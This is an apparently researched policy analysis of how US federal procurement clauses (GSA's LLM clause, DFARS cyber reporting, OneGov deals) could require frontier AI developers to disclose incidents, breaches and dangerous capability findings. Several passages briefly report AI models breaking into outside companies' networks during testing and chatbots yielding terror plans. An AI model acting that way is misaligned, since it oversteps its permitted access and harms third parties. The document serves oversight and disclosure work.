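# Using federal procurement contracts to make AI developers disclose incidents

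## How the federal government buys AI, and where a disclosure clause would fit

The United States government buys AI models from companies known in AI policy as frontier developers, which build the most capable models. They include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A disclosure clause in a contract requires the vendor to report specified events or findings to the government by a deadline. Federal contracts already contain such clauses for other purposes. Defense contractors must report cyberattacks that affect military information, and contractors on larger jobs must report credible evidence of certain crimes connected with the work. A disclosure clause for AI would require frontier developers to report such events or findings about their own models and security.

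AI developers know a good deal that the government does not. They test models before release, can watch how customers use them, and hold the logs when something goes wrong. An agency with the right authority can put a reporting duty in its contracts without waiting for Congress to pass a law, and that duty could apply to widely available tools. When the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases on behalf of other agencies, announced a new OpenAI agreement in September 2026, it said its AI agreements had made these tools available to roughly 3.5 million federal employees. But a contract binds only the company that signs it, and for AI models that company is often not the developer.

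### What a buyer would want to hear about

A safety incident is an event in which an AI system's behavior, or its misuse, causes serious harm or nearly does. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that semi-autonomous models broke into other companies' networks during testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, cited those incidents in questioning whether the developers are fit to help the military build guardrails. An agency that lets the same model operate software on its network can respond to such a disclosure by cutting the model's permissions that day and searching its own logs for similar behavior.

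A security breach is unauthorized access to a developer's systems, secrets, customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Cade Metz reported in The New York Times in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI. Executives had concluded that the hacker took no customer information and was a private individual without known ties to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a disclosure clause would let a federal customer make that assessment itself, and the customer might know things about the intruder that the company does not.

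The third kind of information, a dangerous capability finding, is a test result showing that a model could materially help with severe harm, whether or not any harm has occurred. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025, and announced that it could no longer rule out the model giving significant help to people with basic technical training trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A disclosure clause would have to specify whether a finding includes cases like this one, where the developer has failed to show that a model is safe but has not shown that it is dangerous.

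A capability finding is also harder to present as an ordinary purchasing concern than a breach that exposes an agency's own files. Claude's ability to provide information about pathogens doesn't harm a clerk who uses it to draft letters, though the departments responsible for health, defense and homeland security would like a warning. The government can do some of its own testing on models already on sale. In one such test, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, obtained viable terror plans from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, according to a 2026 FedScoop headline. But the government has no comparable way to test a model that a developer is still keeping in-house.

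### Who writes the terms

Most federal purchasing follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the FAR Council oversees. The council's members are the White House budget office's head of procurement policy and the heads of the Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA. Agencies add their own supplements, such as the Defense Department's DFARS and GSA's GSAR. The White House also steers purchasing through budget office memoranda, including M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on acquiring it.

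To change one of these regulations, the government normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and publish a final version, which can take years. Agencies can act faster with a class deviation, an authorized departure from the regulations for a whole group of contracts. GSA used one to bring into force its clause for large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, on October 19, 2026.

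A procurement regulation binds a vendor only once its text is part of a contract. The contracting officer, the official with authority to sign, change and end a federal contract, is responsible for including it. The office that wants the software cannot bind the government on its own. Each standard clause comes with instructions on when to use it, and the contracting officer follows them in assembling the contract. Some clauses are printed in full and others are cited by number and title, but both kinds are equally binding on the vendor.

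Before signing a contract, the government can make a disclosure clause a condition of the sale. After that, the standard terms for commercial products, which cover most software, require both parties to agree in writing to any change. The government would therefore add a new disclosure clause at the first award, at a renewal, or through an amendment that the vendor chooses to sign.

The government contracts with the prime contractor, not with the companies that supply it. A disclosure clause can reach those suppliers through a flow-down requirement, which obliges the prime to put the same clause into its subcontracts, and each subcontractor to do the same in its own. Suppose a software firm sells an agency a case-management tool built on Claude. Without a flow-down, the firm must report what it knows, which is unlikely to include the results of Anthropic's internal tests. A flow-down would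 require Anthropic to report too, but only if the firm got Anthropic to accept the term. If it did not, the government's complaint would be against the firm. The FAR also limits which of its clauses a prime must pass down when it buys commercial products, so a drafter cannot assume that a disclosure duty will reach subcontractors automatically.

All these contracts are subject to the False Claims Act, which imposes triple damages and per-claim penalties for knowingly false claims on government money. A private person, called a relator, can sue under the Act on the government's behalf and receive a share of any recovery. For a developer that signed a disclosure clause and then hid a breach while billing the government, liability under the Act could be a more serious threat than losing the contract.

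### How the models reach agencies

The best-known route is OneGov, a GSA program begun in 2025 in which GSA negotiates with software makers as though the government were a single customer. The resulting offers are listed on the Multiple Award Schedule, which Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) describes as a contracting platform "with contract terms already set". Agencies that order from the schedule avoid months of negotiation. They must still follow the FAR's ordering procedures, including obtaining quotes, according to GSA's *OneGov IT*, a guide for buyers and vendors. GSA can put a disclosure clause in the schedule contract, so that it applies to every order, or an agency can add one to a single order if it does not conflict with the schedule's terms.

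GSA can negotiate an offer with a developer without having a schedule contract with it. The 2025 Claude offer was available only through the schedule contract of Carahsoft, a large reseller of software to government. As of November 25, 2026, the price list in GSA's *Buy SI* (for "super intelligence," the agency's term for AI) still directed buyers of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok to a reseller. A clause in Carahsoft's contract binds Carahsoft, which may learn of an accident in a developer's laboratory only from press reports.

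GSA regards this as a transitional stage. Warren Blankenship, a GSA official, said the agency was in talks with manufacturers about becoming direct contractors on the schedule (Washington Technology, *OneGov's discounted deals are 'a first step' to longer-term contracts, officials say*, 2026). OpenAI's current agreement already lets agencies order directly, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. If direct contracts become the norm, much of the difficulty of reaching the developer with a disclosure clause would go away, at least for civilian sales.

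Agencies can also buy AI through cloud marketplaces. An agency with an Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure account can rent a developer's model there and pay for it on its cloud bill. The agency's contract may then be with the cloud company or a reseller, leaving the developer one or two contracts removed from the agency.

Integrators put models inside larger products. A prominent example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence and targeting. Claude ran inside it until the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 over the company's insistence on restricting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September that all of the Palantir work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).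 Maven's users now have ChatGPT and Grok. Because the developer can change while the product stays the same, a disclosure clause in a contract of this kind would have to cover whichever model is inside the product at the time, rather than a list of named suppliers that would soon be out of date.

The routes can overlap. An agency can authorize its contractor to order from OneGov for work on a government contract, so an integrator may get a model on terms that GSA negotiated. GSA also runs its own platform, USAi, where federal staff can try models from several developers.

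### What the government pays

The first OneGov offers were close to free. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents. Two of these four offers have since ended. OpenAI's ended on September 30, 2026. Its replacement halves the price of tokens, the small units of text vendors use to measure usage (Will, 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic extended its $1 offer to the end of October, then replaced it with an agreement, announced on October 27, that takes 40% off usage and has no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has kept its price and extended its offer twice, most recently in November (Will,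 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

| Developer | 2025 offer | Terms in force, early December 2026 | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off token usage | December 31, 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off token usage | January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 28, 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |

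The government will next have bargaining leverage in early 2027, when Google's and xAI's offers lapse, and renewal is a natural time to ask for a disclosure clause. Its discounts from OpenAI and Anthropic are locked in for more than two years, so adding a clause sooner would probably require those companies' consent. The move to metered pricing strengthens the government's position somewhat, because a vendor that bills for every token would lose that income by walking away. A vendor that earns 47 cents from an agency would lose almost no current revenue, though it may care about later sales.

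The government can also threaten to stop buying from a developer, and it has done so. On February 27, 2026, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from the schedule and from USAi because President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. A federal court in California paused the order a month later, and GSA withdrew the removal. The dispute had nothing to do with disclosure, but it suggests that the government will use exclusion as a sanction and that a court may block it.

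### The defense agreements

The Defense Department has mostly made its own arrangements for buying AI. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop AI agents for military work, including intelligence and business systems (CDAO, 2025). These are other transaction agreements, a flexible form that the department uses heavily for prototypes and to which most FAR clauses do not automatically apply. The parties negotiate the terms individually, so a disclosure clause would be included only if someone in the government asked for it and the developer agreed. One advantage is that the developer itself signs the agreement, so the clause would bind it directly.

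A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and actual spending can be far lower. The department committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the time of the award, about 1% of the announced value. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, which reproduces federal award data, shows the same total as of March 2026. It also shows that the end date was moved from June 2026 to June 2027, so by those dates OpenAI's agreement is still in force. Google and xAI remain suppliers to the Pentagon. In May 2026 the department signed further agreements with seven companies, including Google and OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*.

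Anthropic's status is less clear. Vincent reports no formal termination of its 2025 award, but the department designated the company a supply-chain risk and by September had moved about 90% of the department's classified work to other developers' models. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation in September and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

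Outsiders can read parts of the four agreements because The Intercept sued for them and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Even with these pages, it can be hard to tell what the parties signed. One released document includes a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the executed contract but withdrew the confirmation hours later, and that OpenAI says it had rejected the wording in a draft. Outsiders would likely have similar trouble checking whether a defense agreement contains a disclosure clause.

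The same documents do show that the Pentagon has considered learning about risks from its vendors. Biddle (2026) found in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that all four agreements have an "information sharing" provision that sets up a two-way exchange. The agreements also express an expectation that developers can help the department understand the risks of coming models and "avoid strategic surprise", which is similar to the reason for wanting dangerous capability findings. But an expectation that a company can help does not oblige it to report a particular test result by a particular date.

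## Reading what current contract terms already require

The GSA clause is the closest thing civilian agencies have to a disclosure clause for AI. GSA wrote it mainly to protect the data that agencies put into large language models (LLMs) and the answers they get back, but it also requires vendors to report certain events. Those reporting duties changed as GSA rewrote the clause twice in 2026.

GSA published the first draft on March 6, according to *AI for Government* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A second draft followed on June 17 in GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by August 3. GSA announced the final version on September 28, and it took effect on October 19.

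The final version is a class deviation. Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, explained how such deviations apply to contracts in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. Contracting officers must use the new text in solicitations issued on or after its effective date. They may also add it to existing contracts, but GSA's regulation then calls for "appropriate consideration", meaning the vendor should get something in return. GSA also planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in a November 6 update, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

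### Notice of security incidents

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained the broadest reporting duty. It required the contractor or its "service provider" to report a confirmed or suspected incident within 72 hours of discovering it. A service provider was any company that supplied, operated or licensed the AI system without being a party to the contract, which would include a developer selling through a reseller.

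The company had to file a report with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, notify the contracting officer and send daily updates until it resolved the incident. Its first notice had to describe, as far as it knew, what had happened, which data was at risk, what it had done so far, how long a full fix would take and how it would prevent a repeat. If the incident involved Government Data (what the government puts into the model and what the model returns), the company also had to keep its logs and other evidence for at least 90 days.

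GSA took its definition of an incident from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. Under that law, an incident is an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates security rules or threatens to. The March draft did not limit its notice requirement to the government's information. GSA did limit the requirement to preserve evidence that way, so it may have deliberately left the limit out of the notice requirement.

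Read literally, the March draft would have covered an intrusion like the one at OpenAI in early 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messages. A vendor would probably have objected that a clause about safeguarding government data was never meant to cover every break-in at the company. A drafter who wants such breaches reported should say so in the clause, for example by naming model weights and internal research systems.

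The same definition covered some safety incidents. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks during testing, they endangered the confidentiality of those companies' systems without lawful authority. But a model that helps someone plan a poisoning doesn't compromise anyone's computer, so the developer would not have had to report it under this requirement.

The draft also did not specify whether "discovery", which started the 72 hours, meant discovery by the reseller or by the developer. It made the contractor responsible for its service provider's compliance, so a reseller such as Carahsoft could have violated its contract because a developer did not disclose a breach.

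The June draft kept the 72-hour deadline and the daily updates, according to the law firm Venable (2026). It also introduced a separate notice, under which a contractor that knew of a failure to follow the clause had 72 hours to tell the contracting officer. According to Wiley, the final version requires this notice only for a "material violation".

It is less clear whether the final clause still requires incident notices. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the clause's main duties but doesn't mention incident notices, daily updates or log preservation. That is weak evidence that GSA dropped them, since a news article wouldn't necessarily list every duty. An agency that wants to rely on these duties should check the text attached to GSA's memo RGO-2026-01 and add any that are missing to its own orders.

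The violation notice would be a poor substitute for an incident notice. If a hacker exploits a previously unknown software flaw to copy an agency's prompts, that is an incident, but a vendor that took every precaution the contract required may not have violated anything. Even a careless vendor must conclude that it violated the contract, and that the violation was material, before it has to give notice. Its lawyers will look for reasons to conclude otherwise, because the government could use the notice against it. An incident notice avoids this problem because the vendor only has to report what happened.

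### Notice of weakened guardrails

The March draft also required vendors to report any change that materially increased a model's bias or weakened its safety guardrails. The report was due within seven days after the vendor identified the change. It had to describe the change and its purpose, how the vendor had evaluated the change, and any new limitations or possible harms. An agency and a vendor could agree to revise this requirement in an individual order, but the draft did not give them that option for the incident notice.

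The June draft included a similar seven-day notice, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), and so does the final clause. Will quotes the final wording as covering a "material change that materially increases" output bias, along with changes that reduce guardrails or make outputs less truthful. Because the bias wording requires both the change and the increase to be material, a vendor can argue that it owes no notice if either was minor.

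Of the duties known to be in the final clause, this one comes closest to requiring reports about a model's behavior. It could be useful if a developer made its model more willing to run commands without asking first, because an agency that heard about the change within a week could tighten the model's permissions.

But the duty applies only when the developer changes something. If an outside researcher finds a prompt that defeats Claude's safeguards, those safeguards are weaker than Anthropic thought, but the duty doesn't apply because Anthropic hasn't changed anything. The agency would want to hear about the flaw as much as if Anthropic had removed the safeguards itself.

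A new model can also be more dangerous than its predecessor without triggering a notice. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make certain weapons. If the GSA clause had applied then, Anthropic could have argued that it had nothing to report because its guardrails had become stronger. The clause does not separately require notice of the test results that led a developer to strengthen its guardrails.

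The March draft would have required vendors to make reasonable efforts to offer access to a replacement model before retiring the old one, with an overlap of 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. Agencies could have used that time to run their own safety tests.

### Information the government must request or find

The March draft's documentation rules came closest to covering dangerous capability findings. They required a vendor to provide, on request, existing commercial documents showing that it complied with the clause. These included system cards, which describe how developers tested a model and what its limitations are, and other information the government needed to evaluate the system's risks.

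An official who knew what to ask for could have used this provision to request the results of a developer's biological weapons tests. The developer could have replied that its internal results were not "commercial documentation", and the draft set no deadline for answering. The draft also did not require developers to volunteer results unknown to the official, and obtaining those results is the main reason to have a disclosure clause.

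The June draft let vendors keep trade secrets out of the documents they provided, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A developer would likely treat its model weights as trade secrets, and perhaps its unpublished test results too. There are good reasons to protect both. A detailed report on how a model helped design a pathogen, for example, could be dangerous if it leaked. But an agency can learn that a model failed a test, and how badly, without receiving the weights or the instructions the model produced. An agency should check whether the final text keeps this exemption, because a broad one could weaken a new disclosure duty.

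The final clause reserves the government's right to run automated tests of the LLM for safety, bias and other factors it chooses. The March draft applied such tests to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which would leave out unreleased models.

According to Will, the government can also suspend its use of the LLM at any time, whereas the June draft allowed a suspension only until the vendor had fixed the performance problems. The broader power lets an agency act on a warning without first proving a violation. It may also make vendors more reluctant to give warnings, since an honest report could immediately lose them business.

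### Which data, systems and companies the clause covers

The final clause applies when an LLM is a material feature of what the government is buying and Government Data goes into the model or comes out of it. This threshold makes sense for a data protection clause, but it leaves out much of what a buyer would want to know about a frontier developer. Model weights, for example, are neither government inputs nor model outputs. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the model behind an agency's chatbot but left the agency's files alone, the developer could argue that it had not violated the clause.

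The final version protects more than prompts and answers. It defines "government usage context", a term the March draft used without explaining, as records that exist because the government used the LLM and that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities. If an intruder copied only the times and volumes of queries from an office that prepares sanctions, those records might qualify even though they contain none of the office's questions, because a sudden surge could be a sign of a coming decision. Wiley explains that the definition of the model's outputs excludes other technical information generated by the system.

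GSA also excluded AI that contractors use internally, as long as they do not deliver it to the government or give the government access to it. A consulting firm therefore does not have to apply the clause to a chatbot that its staff use for expense reports. But the exclusion also appears to cover a frontier developer's unreleased models, including those it is testing or using to write its own code. It would likely have covered the models that broke into outside networks during testing.

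According to Will, the exclusion does not apply if the contracting officer identifies the internal tool as covered. GSA probably had ordinary contractor software in mind for this exception, and a developer might dispute its use to cover research models. An agency could still try it for a specific system, such as a model that the developer uses to maintain the government's version of its product.

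The clause applies to other companies only if they handle the government's data. A prime contractor must pass it down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor an LLM processing Government Data. But the final clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that itself processes, transmits or handles that data. If a cloud company runs a developer's model on its own servers and the developer never sees the agency's prompts, the developer may not count as a subcontractor. The cloud company would then have the reporting duties, even though the developer would know more about the model.

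The clause also requires effort rather than results in several places. A vendor must make "reasonable efforts" to design and train its LLM to prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty, and a prime contractor must use "best efforts" when vetting its AI subcontractors. These standards are sensible, since no developer can guarantee that a model will always be accurate, but they narrow the 72-hour notice. A vendor that made reasonable efforts has not violated the accuracy requirement, however badly the model performed, so it has no violation to report.

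### What commenters objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, and few of the public objections concerned safety incidents. The law firm Alston & Bird grouped the issues commenters raised around GSA's July listening session into six topics. Dangerous capability findings were not one of them, but one topic combined human oversight with incident reporting. The other five were data and intellectual property, commercial practice, political bias, open-source models and the clause's scope.

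Companies objected to the reach of the clause and the work it would create. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that it was unclear when an LLM had "processed" government data and complained about the reporting burden. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents app makers, asked for a narrower scope and time to fix violations. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), a contractors' association, argued that some duties were unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that a contractor is using its model.

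Several large companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, criticized the June draft of GSA's rule, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The draft had assigned duties by a company's role, such as developing or operating the model. Nvidia argued that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely adopted that approach in the final version, which removed those roles and tied the flow-down to the handling of government data.

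Nvidia's principle works well for protecting an agency's files but poorly for disclosure, because the company that developed and tested a model is most likely to know about its dangerous capabilities. A drafter could keep the final clause's approach for data duties and write a separate flow-down clause for reports about the model.

Civil-society groups focused on political influence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology jointly criticized the "unbiased AI principles" in the March draft, which required AI systems to be truthful and to avoid favoring "ideological dogmas". GSA removed most of this language from the final version but kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

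Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject vendors whose content they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considered the final clause a significant improvement but thought an administration could still use it to pressure vendors. A disclosure clause raises the same concern if it requires reports of "harmful" behavior without defining the term, because officials could use those reports to punish a developer for its model's politics.

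GSA made other concessions on cost and supply. It had already replaced the March draft's ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize the use of" systems under American control, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final version exempts fully open models from the flow-down of the foreign-control rules. It also caps what a vendor owes for decommissioning a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the value of the affected order. The final definition of protected usage data closely resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed at the listening session.

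GSA kept the guardrail notice and its seven-day deadline through both rounds of comments. This suggests GSA will defend a duty to report on model behavior even when vendors complain about the paperwork. The evidence is modest, since vendors may have tolerated the notice only because its trigger is so narrow.

### White House memos

GSA based the March draft on M-25-22, the White House budget office's 2025 memo on buying AI, which directs agencies to put certain terms in their AI contracts. Such memos instruct agencies, not vendors. The law firm Wiley described the link between the draft and the memo in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, and Crowell & Moring traced the draft's ban on training models with Government Data to the same memo.

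M-25-22 replaced M-24-18, a 2024 Biden administration memo that addressed vendor reporting of serious AI incidents. The older memo is a useful precedent because it treated AI incidents as a separate category that vendors might have to report. GSA's March draft instead used the information-security definition of an incident, which covers a model's behavior only when it threatens information or a computer system.

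The government has been more willing to ask about political bias. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow the unbiased AI principles, and a later budget office memo covers how to apply it. According to Will, the final GSA clause still lets the government request documentation and testing methods connected with those principles. So the government already makes information about a developer's testing a condition of sale. A dangerous capability clause would extend that practice to a different kind of test and require the developer to report certain results without being asked.

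### Rules still in development

Two further measures could add reporting duties, mainly for security breaches. One is a FAR rule, proposed in June 2026, on controlled unclassified information, sensitive government information that agencies must protect even though it is not classified. The rule would set a 72-hour reporting deadline, as the Defense Department's existing clause on cyber incidents does. A FAR rule could reach contractors across the government, including many that never sign a GSA contract.

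Reporting under the proposed rule would still depend on what information was involved. If an agency's staff pasted controlled documents into a chatbot and a hacker stole the conversations, the vendor might have to report the theft. The rule would not cover the theft of a developer's weights or safety research unless those files contained controlled information.

Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys and to apply it through procurement. The department could use that framework to require reports of attempts to steal model weights, which would fill a gap left by rules that protect only government information. But a developer can comply with a security standard without telling the government about every attack, so the department would have to write the reporting duty separately.

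The table compares these terms with the three kinds of information a disclosure clause could cover. "Empty" means the term does not require a vendor to volunteer that kind of information.

| Term | Status in early December 2026 | Safety incident | Security breach | Dangerous capability finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause, March draft | Replaced | Only if it was also an information-security incident, or followed a change that weakened guardrails | Confirmed or suspected incidents, within 72 hours | Empty; existing documents on request |
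| GSA clause, June draft | Replaced | Weakened guardrails, within seven days | Incidents, within 72 hours | Empty; documents on request, except trade secrets |
| GSA clause, final version | In force | Weakened guardrails, within seven days; material violations of the clause, within 72 hours | Material violations of the clause, within 72 hours; separate incident notice unconfirmed | Empty |
| Defense cyber clause | In force | Empty | Cyber incidents affecting military information, within 72 hours | Empty |
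| FAR rule on controlled unclassified information | Proposed | Empty | Incidents involving that information, within 72 hours | Empty |
| Section 1513 | Law; needs contract terms to bind vendors | Empty | Empty until the department writes a reporting duty | Empty |

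## Learning from cyber incident reporting by defense contractors

The Defense Department has required contractors to report cyberattacks for more than a decade, and its experience is the best available evidence of how a disclosure clause works after companies sign it. Many contractors reported late or left out basic facts, and some decided that the duty did not apply to them. Officials who depended on a contractor often did not know it had been attacked, even when another part of the government did.

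### Which systems and incidents the clause covers

The department's reporting rule is a DFARS clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). It applies to unclassified computer systems that a contractor owns, or that someone runs for it, if they hold or transmit "covered defense information", which is unclassified information that the government requires people to protect, such as technical drawings of a weapon. The department may supply it or the contractor may produce it during the work.

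The clause defines a cyber incident broadly, as actions taken through computer networks that compromise information or have an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or its contents, so an event can count without proof that a hacker took anything. But a contractor has to report an incident only if it affects a covered system, the defense information on it, or the contractor's ability to provide "operationally critical support". This support consists of transport and logistics services that the government has designated as essential to moving or supplying forces in a contingency.

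As under the GSA clause, a developer could usually treat the theft of a public model's weights as outside these limits. The department also leaves the clause out of contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf items, according to *Subpart 204.73*, the DFARS instructions on using it. A developer that sells the military the same product it sells everyone else might argue that this exemption applies. The clause is not automatically part of other transaction agreements such as the four AI awards of July 2025.

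The clause can still apply to AI companies indirectly. A contractor that uses an outside cloud provider to store or process covered information must ensure that the provider follows the clause's reporting and evidence rules. If a missile maker's engineers paste controlled drawings into a hosted chatbot, the company hosting it would probably count as such a provider. When the department buys cloud services for itself, a separate DFARS clause requires the vendor to report incidents in those services.

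### What a contractor must do after an incident

Suppose an engineering firm finds malicious software on a server that holds controlled missile drawings. The firm must look for evidence that an intruder reached the drawings and identify the affected computers, files and user accounts. It must also check other systems on its network that the intruder may have entered.

The firm has 72 hours from discovery to report the incident through DIBnet, the department's web portal for defense contractors. It needs a department-approved digital certificate to file, and a firm that applies for one only after an attack could lose much of that time.

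If the firm has isolated the malicious software, it must send a copy to the Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), not to the contracting officer. It must also keep relevant network monitoring data and images (complete copies) of the affected systems for at least 90 days after filing the report, so that the department has time to request them or decline.

The department can then request access to any other information or equipment it needs for a forensic analysis. If it decides to assess the damage, the contracting officer will ask the firm for the evidence it has preserved. An AI clause could borrow these rules with few changes, though a developer would also need to keep the version of the model involved so that investigators could rerun it.

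The contractor must put the same clause into any subcontract that involves covered defense information or operationally critical support, including subcontracts for commercial products. A subcontractor reports directly to the Department of Defense and gives the company above it only the incident number. This arrangement would suit AI sales through resellers, because a developer such as Anthropic could report a breach of its systems to the government without describing it to a reseller such as Carahsoft.

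The department also reassures contractors, in *Subpart 204.73*, that a report "shall not, by itself, be interpreted as evidence" that their security was inadequate or that they otherwise violated the clause. A contracting officer must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging a contractor's compliance.

The words "by itself" allow the officer to consider the incident alongside other evidence. The department may also share what it learns with law enforcement and counterintelligence investigators. A company that ignored the required protections therefore still has a reason not to report, although one with good security can report without much worry.

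### What the Senate found in 2014

An earlier reporting clause failed almost completely. U.S. Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment around the world, relies heavily on commercial airlines and shipping companies. In 2010 it began adding a clause to its contracts that required companies to report certain intrusions. More than 80 companies became subject to the clause, but by August 2013 the command had received only two reports. Both companies that filed them later told Senate investigators that they had not thought the clause required them to report.

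The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, made public in September 2014, identified about 50 successful intrusions or other cyber events aimed at the command's contractors in the year from June 2012. At least 20 were successful intrusions by sophisticated groups of the kind often linked to foreign governments. Investigators attributed all 20 to China, and the command knew about only two of them.

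The committee also asked 11 contractors about intrusions into their networks in the first half of 2013. Eight were not aware of any, though the committee noted that this did not mean there had been none. The other three listed 32, including one from that August. The government linked 11 of the 32 to sophisticated groups, and the command had heard about one of those 11 intrusions.

The three companies had different reasons for not reporting. The first had 24 of the 32 intrusions. The command had included the reporting clause in its contract only as an option and never exercised it. The second thought the clause covered only one network, run by a subcontractor, but later found contract documents on several others, including its own. The third, an airline, decided that none of its four intrusions was reportable but told the command about one out of caution.

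Poor drafting caused much of this. The command wanted to hear about any intrusion that gave someone access to a system holding its data. But the clause began by referring to intrusions that "affect" the data, which one airline took to mean only those where the intruder stole or corrupted something. None of the contractors that discussed the clause with the committee understood it as the command did. The clause also depended on companies recognizing when an attacker was a sophisticated group, and some lacked the evidence to tell.

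Even the reporting duty that the command intended was too narrow, so better wording would not have fully solved the problem. Some airlines had promised planes for emergencies but did almost no military flying in peacetime, so they held little defense data. In 2011 these airlines accounted for more than 57% of the long-range passenger capacity pledged to the military, as the command valued it. A foreign government could have gained lasting access to their networks years before a war without accessing military files, and the airlines would not have been required to report it.

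The government also failed to use information it already had. The FBI or a defense agency knew about nearly all of the 20 Chinese intrusions. The committee found no rule that should have stopped these agencies from telling the command, but they often didn't realize that the victims were its contractors. The command did not send the FBI a list of its contractors until January 2014, when the inquiry was almost over. The list named 80 companies but did not identify those whose services were critical.

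The command responded by requiring contractors to report any suspected breach, according to Defense One's *After hacks, Transcom to require contractors to report data breaches* (2014). Its commander and his likely successor told the committee in July 2015 that the command had made progress, according to FCW's *Transportation Command upbeat in cyber progress report* (2015). This is weak evidence that reporting improved, since both men had an interest in reassuring the committee.

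### The laws that followed

Before the inquiry ended, Congress had already passed the 2013 defense authorization act, which directed the department to require reports from contractors cleared to handle classified information. But the requirement covered only networks that held certain protected defense information, so it had the same gap as the command's clause.

After the inquiry, the committee added a provision to the next defense bill. Gillis explained in *Hackers enter systems of TRANSCOM contract carriers* that it directed the department to designate "operationally critical contractors" and tighten their duty to report successful intrusions known or suspected to be by governments. Congress enacted the provision as section 1632 of the 2015 defense authorization act. The following year, Congress protected contractors from lawsuits over complying with the reporting requirements, except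 in cases of willful misconduct.

The department rewrote its DFARS clause in August 2015. The clause had covered only controlled technical information, and the new version added other kinds of defense information and the systems holding them. It also required contractors to report incidents that affect operationally critical support.

That last duty is a precedent for requiring reports because the government depends on a company, even if the attacker never touches government data. An agency that relied on one developer's model for essential work could use the same reasoning to ask for reports of stolen weights. But the agency would have to name the service in the contract, as the department must do for its critical transport contractors.

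### Late and incomplete reports

The best evidence on the newer clause comes from GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022). GAO found that DC3 received more than 1,500 mandatory reports from contractors between September 2015 and the end of 2021. (The 12,000 incidents in the summary of GAO's review happened on the department's own networks, not those of contractors.)

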